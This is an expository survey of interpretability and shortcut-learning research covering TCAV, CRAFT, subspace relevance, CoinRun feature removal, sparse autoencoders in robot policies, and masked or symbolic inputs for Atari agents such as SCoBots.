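The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that hardly matters can score as high as one that decides the answer. It also doesn't show where in the picture the network found the concept. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis and colleagues address both problems, using the example of a classifier that might recognise a golf ball by its round shape or by its dimples. For each channel k, they subtract its average activity on random pictures from its average activity on concept pictures. The result, p_k, measures how closely the channel goes with the concept. The concept map is

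M = max(0, Σ_k p_k F_k),

where F_k is channel k's grid of activity for the picture they want to explain. To measure importance, they use integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel contributed to the class at each position. They weight these contributions by p_k and by M, then add them up.

In one example, a classifier labelled an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. This identifies a texture, which an ordinary map of the ox could not do. For golf balls, "spherical" and "dimples" contributed more in some earlier layers than in the last one. The pattern also varied between networks, so comparing two properties in a single layer could be misleading.

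De Santis and colleagues also tested their method on networks with a known shortcut. They trained five classifiers on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square that matched the class. They then gave the networks pictures with the wrong tags, and the drop in accuracy showed how much each network relied on tags. The method's importance scores largely followed these drops. The TCAV scores for the cucumber, taxi and zebra concepts were almost the same for the first four networks, even though the importance of these concepts varied widely.

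The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to answer "zebra" whenever the cucumber and taxi tags were missing. The method correctly gave the zebra tag almost no importance, but a map can't highlight the missing tags that the network relied on. The experiment also treated each tag as one concept, and every letter had its own colour of square, so the results don't show whether the networks used the letter or the colour.

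Telling colour from edges depends heavily on the choice of example pictures. A tester who wants a vector for "red" needs red things of many shapes, and the random pictures should include the same shapes in other colours. If all the red examples are cars, the vector will mix red with everything else that cars have in common. De Santis and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept when they collected them with a search engine, 120 when they took them from a texture collection, and 200 when they generated them. They usually compared these with 500 random pictures. They say the method's main limitation is the work of collecting examples.

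### Letting software propose the concepts

CRAFT needs no concept pictures. Fel and colleagues take many images that the network assigned to one class, cut them into crops and record a layer's activity for each crop. They put the results in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel, and approximate it as

A ≈ U Wᵀ,

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each column of W is a concept, a fixed mixture of channels, and U records how much of each concept is in each crop. To measure importance, the software varies the amounts of all the concepts at random and calculates how much of the variation in the output is due to each one, including its interactions with the others. If a concept is hard to interpret, the software can repeat the process in an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.

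Fel and colleagues asked people to predict the output of a classifier with a known bias that distinguished huskies from wolves. By the last of three sessions, people with CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people with Grad-CAM maps and 62.9% for people with no explanation. In a similar test with two species of fox, people with CRAFT's explanations were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% for people with no explanation. Concepts that software finds may help people with some problems but not others.

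Crops could help separate colour from outline, because a crop from the middle of a car door contains paint but no outline. However, the method does not specifically target this distinction, and a crop from the edge of the car contains both.

CRAFT looks for patterns that explain the network's activity, whether or not they affect the output, and checks their importance afterwards. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, include the output in the search from the start. Let a be the list of channel activities at one position, and c the list of relevance per unit of activity. The total relevance is a · c. The software divides the space of possible activities into groups of perpendicular directions, called subspaces, and calculates for each group U_k

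R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c).

These amounts add up to the total relevance, so the groups' maps also add up to the original map. The software then adjusts the directions so that each group has high relevance for some images and no group accounts for nearly all of the relevance.

A small example shows why it helps to include c. Suppose two channels have activities of 3 and 1, and the response is their sum, so a = (3, 1), c = (1, 1) and the total relevance is 4. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the activity is 4/√2 and c is 2/√2, so the relevance, their product, is 4. Along (1, −1)/√2, the activity is 2/√2 but c is 0, so the relevance is 0. If the difference between the channels encoded the car's colour, someone could read the colour from the activity even though the colour had no effect on the response.

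Chormai and colleagues used 500 images per class and 20 positions in each. They tested a split into four groups by removing the image patches that each group's map ranked highest. On their scale, where lower is better, the original single map scored 5.97, a random split 4.07 and their method 2.81. The random split gives more than half of the improvement, so it is fairer to compare their method with the random split than with the single map. A split also scores better on this test when its maps highlight different places, such as a basketball and a player's face. A car's colour and outline overlap, so a good score is weak evidence that the method can separate them.

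An example with butterflies is more encouraging. One group of directions responded to yellow surfaces on two kinds of butterfly, and another responded to white dots on two other kinds. However, a third group responded to the orange and black pattern of monarch wings, which combines colour with texture. The researchers named all three groups by looking at example images.

They also used a subspace to remove a shortcut. A classifier relied on watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. One of four subspaces picked out images with the watermark fairly well (a score of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of other objects, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting that subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but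 required pictures with added watermarks.

### Removing a feature from a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early study of agents, examined a network that played CoinRun. In this game, a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for each level. The network received one 64-by-64-pixel colour frame at a time, with the character's speed shown in two small squares in the corner.

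The researchers calculated how much each channel in the third convolutional layer contributed to the estimated value, then used the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT to reduce these contributions to a few features. Example frames suggested that one feature detected buzzsaws, another detected coins and a third detected enemies moving left. To remove a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

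P = I − v vᵀ / (vᵀ v),

which makes the next layer ignore any activity along v and leaves everything else unchanged. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
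| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits changed behaviour as predicted. Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed about 34 times as often because of buzzsaws and no more often because of enemies. The last row shows that some of the agent's ability to respond to buzzsaws remained. Removing the feature raised buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, only 39% of the 31.83-point increase when the buzzsaws were invisible. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They tried repeating the edit, but couldn't raise the 39% much beyond 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

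The name "buzzsaw feature" also overstates what the feature detects. At one moment, the estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the character, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. At another, it rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. These errors suggest the features respond to combinations of colour and simple shape that usually indicate an object. Hilton and colleagues thought the network's early layers consisted mostly of memorised colour configurations, because the game has only a few visual patterns to tell apart.

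They proposed that features are easier to interpret when the training environment varies at the same level. CoinRun varies where objects are but hardly varies how they look, and the features they could interpret were about objects. When they trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so the exact figures matter less than the trend. If the idea is right, this approach will have most difficulty with properties that never varied in training, such as the colour of the vans at the depot, and these are often the ones a tester most needs to check.

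### Features in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are harder to take apart. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain that these models represent more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of several quantities. Researchers call this superposition. To undo it, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity x as

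x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each u is a learned direction and each α is the strength of that feature. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active at once.

Ahmed and colleagues chose a list of concepts before looking at the features. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, including in recorded attempts they hadn't used to choose the name. For concepts about the next action, such as "arm going down next", they also held the feature at a high value while the robot worked and recorded what the arm did. In a policy called OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Holding random features at the same strength didn't steer the arm.

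This is strong evidence that the features can control movement, but they are features of the action rather than the image. A name such as "gripper near the bowl" only means the feature is active when the gripper is near the bowl. The policy might get this information from the bowl's colour, its rim or its usual place on the table.

Other recent studies link features to success and failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more active in failed or successful attempts, and by the part of the scene where they are active. This identifies an outcome and a region, but not a visual property. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examines features that coincide with events in a robot's behaviour. Suppressing them made two policies succeed less often,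 according to a summary by Grant, Zhao and Wang in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). They also describe an experiment by Swann and colleagues in which changing features altered which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction. This experiment bears more directly on how a policy recognises an object.

Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't show whether a policy is responding to an object or to a location, because the object was always in the same place in training. They instead recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the policy was doing another task in a different scene. With π0.5, the arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In a similar test on a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm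 still went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on nothing.

The inserted activity therefore specified where to go rather than which object to find. In the π0.5 test, it went into two late layers of the part that generates actions, where the network may already have turned the image into a movement. The result doesn't show which property of the object the earlier layers used to choose that movement. But it is a good reason to test a feature with the cup in a different place before calling it "red cup".

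### When the name is wrong

One channel can respond to several unrelated things. The coin feature in CoinRun also responded strongly to a white square in the corner of the frame that indicated the character was running right at full speed. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel that responded to waves around boats, blankets on beds and birds' feathers. Someone who looked only at pictures of boats might have called it "water". Checking reference images from several classes, or from several positions in the frame, makes this kind of mistake less likely.

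Correlated concepts are harder to handle, because the example images may not reveal the problem. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied networks that learn to predict named concepts. One network still predicted the colour, length and shape of a bird's bill after the researchers had removed the bill from the picture. It had presumably learned to infer the bill from the rest of the bird.

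They then trained networks on computer-drawn scenes, controlling how often two shapes, a ring and a many-sided ball, appeared together. The networks learned both shapes up to a correlation of about 0.9. Above that, they still recognised the ring but became worse at recognising the ball. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on scenes without this correlation was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball. An ordinary test set wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would have had the same correlation as the training images.

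Colour and shape are often correlated like this. In a collection of German traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues found that a yellow main colour and a square shape were among the most strongly correlated pairs. A "square" detector trained on these signs could actually be detecting yellow. In the computer-drawn scenes, giving more weight to images with only one of the two concepts raised accuracy for the ball from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This remedy needs at least some images in which the concepts occur separately, and the example pictures for TCAV must include such images too.

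Even a correctly named feature may not affect the agent's response. Grant and colleagues could easily read the written instruction from the internal activity of their robot policies. Yet on one set of tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often with an empty instruction (96.0%) as with the correct one (99.2%). Similarly, finding a car's colour in a driving model's internal activity wouldn't show that the colour affects the steering.

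### What suppression and steering add

Suppressing a feature tests whether the network uses it, and the result can be quite different from what the maps suggest. Suppose we change the invented agent's response from the sum of its two units to

2 × (red + outline − 2),

with 0 as the minimum. For the red car, the response is still 2 × (2 + 2 − 2) = 4. The propagation rule divides relevance according to the units' contributions and ignores the constant, so each unit still gets 2 and all three maps stay the same. If we suppress the red unit in the original agent, the response falls from 4 to 2. In the new agent, it falls to 0, because this agent needs both red and an outline.

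A suppression test, like a single property edit, can understate a feature's importance when the network has redundant cues, as the CoinRun agent had for buzzsaws. Steering can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation if it holds a feature far above its usual value, much as a strange edit produces an unfamiliar frame. Steering therefore shows that the feature can change the response, but not how much it does so in normal operation.

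The tools themselves can also impair the agent's performance. Grant and colleagues replaced the activity of π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, based on an average over 50 parts of the planned action. The reconstruction captured over 95% of the variation in the activity, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though no features had been suppressed. A tester therefore needs to compare the suppression results with a run that has the autoencoder in place and every feature intact. Suppressing random features of similar strength is another useful control.

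Suppression confirms that a feature affects behaviour, but not that its name is right. The increase in buzzsaw failures shows that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, and it would have looked the same whether the feature responded to grey metal or to jagged edges. To find out, we can combine suppression with a property edit. For the original invented agent, the responses are:

| | Red car | Blue car, same brightness |
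|---|---|---|
| Both units active | 4 | 2 |
| Red unit suppressed | 2 | 2 |

Repainting the car lowers the response by 2 when the red unit is active and has no effect when it is suppressed, so the colour affects the response only through the red unit. If repainting still had some effect after suppression, that effect would have to come through other units. The same test would suit the CoinRun agent. Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible but didn't report repainting them or rounding off their teeth. Making each change with the buzzsaw feature intact and then removed would show how much of the agent's sensitivity to colour and to edges depends on that feature.

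## Building agents whose inputs separate objects from their properties

Property edits and suppression tests examine an agent that learned from whole frames and could have learned to respond to anything in them. A developer building a new agent can instead control what its policy receives. If the input contains no colour, the policy can't respond to colour.

Let x be a frame and m(x) the simplified input that software makes from it. If x′ is the same frame with the car repainted, and m removes colour, then

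m(x) = m(x′), and therefore π(m(x)) = π(m(x′))

for every policy π. No test is needed to establish this, and it also holds in situations that nobody has thought of.

The eight-pixel strip shows how far the guarantee goes. Suppose the software replaces the car's pixels with 1 and the background with 0. The bright car and the dark car both become 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The formulas of the three agents then give these responses:

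| Masked strip | Agent A (colour) | Agent B (edges) | Agent C (object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright car | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Dark car | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Car narrowed to two pixels | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Agent A can no longer respond to brightness, so its formula now measures the car's width. The mask rules out colour, but an unknown agent could still be responding to the width, the ends of the block or a block of exactly four pixels.

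### Masks, planes and lists

Blüml and colleagues compared several such inputs in their study of masked frames. The OCAtari software reads the objects' positions from the game's memory and puts a rectangular box around each object. Object masks keep the greyscale pixels inside the boxes and blank out the background. Binary masks fill every box with white. Class masks fill each box with a shade for its object's type, and planes show each type in a separate black-and-white image. A semantic vector replaces the picture with a list of numbers.

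| Input | Colour | Edges inside the object | Outline | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object masks | kept as brightness | kept | kept | kept |
| Binary masks | removed | removed | replaced by a box | kept |
| Class masks | replaced by a shade for the type | removed | replaced by a box | kept |
| Planes | removed | removed | replaced by a box | kept |
| Semantic vector | absent unless the designer lists it | removed | reduced to width and height | kept as numbers |

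Motion survives in all five, because the agents receive four masked frames at a time, or a vector drawn from the last two frames.

Blüml and colleagues trained three agents on each input with the same algorithm, PPO, and then tested them on recoloured games. The table shows scores before and after the change:

| Change | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
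| Freeway: cars black | 33.06 → 22.44 | 33.00 → 33.38 | 32.44 → 32.56 | 33.19 → 33.31 | 30.38 → 30.25 |
| Boxing: boxers red and blue | 97.06 → 76.75 | 98.56 → 96.19 | 97.44 → 96.94 | 99.12 → 98.50 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 323.75 → 170.50 | 360.00 → 348.62 | 270.62 → 289.19 | 379.69 → 373.81 | 48.81 → 47.19 |

Agents given the four inputs without colour kept almost all of their scores, as guaranteed, and the small differences are probably due to chance. The semantic vector's result on Breakout shows that an agent can be unaffected by repainting and still play badly.

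Object masks remove the background but still let the agent use an object's appearance, and these agents lost points in all three games. The Freeway result is harder to interpret because the software may blank out the background with black, as it does in binary masks. If so, a black car nearly disappears from an object mask, and the agent may have lost the whole car and not just its usual shade.

Sorting objects by type can create a new weakness. When the enemies in Amidar became pigs, the agents with binary masks scored about the same, but the score of those with planes fell from 526 to 108. Perhaps the software classed the pigs as a new type and moved them to a plane that had been empty throughout training.

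### Unnecessary for the task or unused by this agent

The binary-mask agents crossed the road just as well with black cars, so an agent can play Freeway well without knowing the cars' colours. However, an ordinary pixel agent with a similar score may still depend on colour. The object-mask agents learned the same game with the same algorithm and reached the same score, but they lost 32% of it when the cars turned black, because their input still contained the cars' appearance and they had come to depend on it.

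A high score from a colour-blind agent shows that at least one good policy ignores colour. An agent trained on full frames might learn that policy or an equally good one that uses colour, and only a test on that agent can show which it learned.

A colour-blind agent may score low because its training failed rather than because the task needs colour. In Frostbite, all the PPO agents scored between 47 and 63, whether or not they received colour, while a pixel agent trained with DQN scored 2,409.

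The same caution applies when a comparison between agents suggests a cause. New colours in Riverraid cut the pixel agent's score by 95%, but the object-mask agents' scores fell only from 7,939 to 7,674. The pixel agent may have depended on the colours of the background, which could be tested by recolouring only the background. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the object-mask agents are different agents and the pixel agent could also have depended on the colours of the objects.

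### Why naming the properties did not prevent the shortcut

The semantic vector separates objects from their properties most completely, but agents using it did worst in the test that exposed the Pong shortcut. All the agents scored a perfect 21 in the normal game. The table gives their scores against the motionless ("lazy") and invisible ("hidden") opponents from the earlier Pong tests.

| Opponent | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Semantic vector |
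|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 20.00 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 12.44 | −21.00 |
| Hidden | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 | −20.88 |

A score of −21 means that the agent lost every point. Its input contained the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle as separate numbers, so it had the information it needed to play properly. But the two numbers were almost interchangeable in training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the ball's height. Listing a property separately lets a designer remove or test it, but doesn't stop the agent from using it for the wrong purpose.

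Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks helped because convolutional networks combine nearby pixels first. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. A list of numbers doesn't place nearby objects next to each other in this way. This may partly explain the result, but pixel agents use convolutional networks too and still fell to −4.38, so removing the background must also have mattered. The vector agents also differed in receiving two frames instead of four.

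The ranking of the masks is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% interval for binary masks ran from −2 to 20. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action to add randomness, planes scored 16.88 against the lazy enemy and object masks scored 12.06. The vector agents still lost badly, scoring −19.25.

### Why stopped cars still caused failure

When the cars in Freeway were stopped, the agents given object masks, binary masks or the semantic vector scored 0, while the agent given class masks scored 5.12 and the one given planes scored 7.81. These inputs remove some or all of the cars' appearance but preserve their positions and motion, which changed when the cars were stopped.

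Blüml and colleagues describe this version as trivially easy, so a score of 0 suggests the agents were holding back. Like the pixel agents, they may have learned to wait for a car to move on, and an input without colour does not prevent that.

### Reading a decision from a concept bottleneck

A masked agent still makes its decisions inside a network that nobody can easily read. In a concept bottleneck, everything the policy uses must pass through a layer of named quantities. Delfosse and colleagues, who discovered the Pong shortcut, designed agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) around two such layers. They build an agent in four steps:

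1. Software lists the objects in recent frames with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, width, height, main colour and orientation.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed or the name of its colour.
3. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these quantities.
4. An algorithm called VIPER fits a decision tree that imitates the network, and the tree becomes the policy.

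A person can find out why the agent chose an action by following the path through the tree. At one moment in a skiing game, the agent chose "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. No test on the path used the flag's colour, so repainting the flag couldn't have changed the decision unless it also changed the measured distance.

If an unwanted property appears, the designer can delete it from the list and retrain. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent, and the retrained agent could play both the normal game and the version with a hidden opponent. They also deleted colour from the guided agents for all nine games they tested, usually with little harm. In Freeway, for example, the guided agents scored 32.9 and the agents with the full list scored 32.8.

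In Boxing, however, the guided agents scored 69.0, while agents given the full list scored 97.1. The guided agents' shorter list also lacked the boxers' previous positions and speeds, so the result doesn't show which deletion caused the loss. The designer could find out by restoring the properties one at a time.

### Editing a tree without retraining

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the tree into a short Python program. They run the current tree in the game, record what the original neural network would do in each situation, add these examples to the collection and fit a new tree. After ten rounds, they keep the tree that plays best.

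The tests in these trees can compare two quantities, as in "is the player's height minus the ball's height below 5?" Each test in an ordinary tree compares one quantity with a fixed number, and such trees scored far below the networks on the Atari games. SCoBots also need comparisons. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the SCoBots' trees did worse in six of the nine games.

One of the six tests in the Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle, `Enemy.y`, which Kohler and colleagues replaced with `Ball.y`. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer failed against the lazy enemy. The edit needed no retraining, but a pixel agent can't be fixed this way because it has no single line to change.

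Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, but none of the trees did so in Tennis. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, Kohler and colleagues' Pong program got the highest ratings of four methods for explainability, interpretability and trust. The ratings were opinions, and the survey didn't test whether people could find an unwanted property or predict a failure.

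A tree explains its own decisions, but not necessarily those of the network it imitates. In Pong, a tree that follows the opponent's paddle would agree with a ball-following network almost all the time. Someone reading the tree could then conclude that the network uses a shortcut when it doesn't, or miss one that it does use. Reading the tree is only reliable if the tree itself will control the game or the vehicle.

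### Is masking enough?

Delfosse and colleagues argue that people need named concepts to detect and correct an agent's mistakes, and that some games need particular concepts, such as the colour of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues, a group that includes Delfosse, reply that masks can reduce the Pong shortcut without any symbolic description. A designer of symbolic agents has to choose the properties for each game, and a short list can leave out something the agent needs, while adding too many properties gives it more opportunities for shortcuts. With masks, the network learns which details of the objects matter.

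Results on Skiing support the case for masks. Binary masks remove the skier's orientation, which SCoBots list, but agents with binary masks scored nearly the same as pixel agents (−3,264 and −3,204). Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agent can work out the skier's direction from several frames.

Their reply is convincing for the Pong scores. But the masked frames still contained the opponent's paddle, so the object-mask agents' score of 20.00, though good, doesn't guarantee that they ignore it. Deleting the paddle from a SCoBot's list makes it impossible for the agent to use it. The researchers also knew to test a lazy enemy because a readable tree had already exposed the shortcut. Masking can make an agent more robust without revealing what it still relies on.

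In their larger study of altered games, Blüml and colleagues also tested agents on Freeway with the cars stopped. The SCoBot agents, whose policies are readable trees, scored 41, compared with 30 in the normal game, while the agents with a semantic vector, which is a list of properties, scored 0. Both kinds of agent used named properties, so the way the policy combined them must have mattered, as well as the choice of properties. Like the other object-based agents, though, the trees lost many points when the rules of some games changed.

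### When the removed property matters

In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts change colour when the player can safely eat them. An invented example shows what an agent loses if it can't tell. Suppose one ghost in five is safe, eating it brings 200 points, and touching a dangerous ghost costs a life worth 1,000. An agent that sees the colour eats the safe ghosts and avoids the others, for an average of 40 points per encounter. An agent that can't distinguish them would average

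0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −760

if it chased every ghost, so the best it can do is run from all of them and earn nothing.

The actual scores were 5,880 for object masks, 4,833 for binary masks, 4,549 for class masks, 7,188 for planes and 1,697 for the semantic vector. Binary masks scored 18% lower than object masks. Losing the ghosts' colour could explain the drop, but binary masks also removed every other detail of the objects' appearance. They still beat the pixel agents' 3,174. The high score for planes is harder to interpret because the software may have listed safe ghosts as a separate type, in which case the planes preserved the information that the colour had carried.

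The drawback of object masks is clearer in Riverraid, where removing the background protected the agents from one shortcut but led them to another. The masks removed the riverbanks, but the agents still scored about 8,000, apparently because they had learned the river's course from repeated play. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river to a straight channel, the object-mask agents' score dropped to 2,904, a loss of 63%. The pixel agents, which could see the banks, lost only 15%.

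Lists of properties can have similar gaps. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent playing Seaquest can't learn to surface for air at the right time if the oxygen level isn't on its list. Walls are also often missing, because software that detects objects may treat a maze as background.

### Masks that guide a robot

Robot researchers have recently adopted masks too, but mostly to direct a policy's attention and not to restrict its input. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, use masks only while they adapt a policy to a new task. A separate network marks the robot and the relevant objects, and training minimises

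L = L_action + λ × average of ‖a / Σa − w / Σw‖²,

where L_action measures errors in the robot's movements, a is the policy's attention to each patch of the image, w is the mask's value there and λ sets the weight of the second term. The finished policy sees the full image and doesn't use the mask.

Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 in scenes with irrelevant objects that hadn't appeared in training. The method raised the policy's average success rate from 41% to 71% over eight simulated tasks, and from 27% to 53% over five tasks on a real arm, where the additions included an opened cabinet door. In the cluttered simulations, the overlap between the policy's attention and human-drawn masks also rose from 0.16 to 0.92. The policy was trained directly to increase this overlap, so the success rates are much better evidence that the method works. They show that the robot became less sensitive to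 clutter, but not which property of the target it uses.

Other systems also leave colour available. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) gives the policy masks alongside the camera image and removes no pixels. *Mask World Model* (2026) trains a network to predict future masks, but the finished policy receives only ordinary colour images. *MaskWAM* (2026) takes masks as input and also learns to predict them. It succeeded in 90.4% of trials with unfamiliar objects nearby, compared with 52.9% for a version of the earlier policy π0 that also used masks.

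Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, restricted the input further. They studied a planner for simulated driving that receives a description of the objects around the car instead of camera images, so they could easily move, add or remove one object and see how the plan changed. The planner had still learned shortcuts, which they traced partly to the rigid behaviour of the expert driver it had copied and to the small variety of obstacles in its training data.

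A real car or robot would also need a detector to produce such a description from its cameras. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection by hiding objects at random 5% of the time and adding small errors to their positions. Neural versions of their agents learned to play about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. A detector that regularly misses cars in unusual colours is a more serious problem than random errors, because repainting a car then changes m(x) and the guarantee no longer holds. So the tester has to repaint the car in the camera image and check that the detector still reports the same object in the same place.
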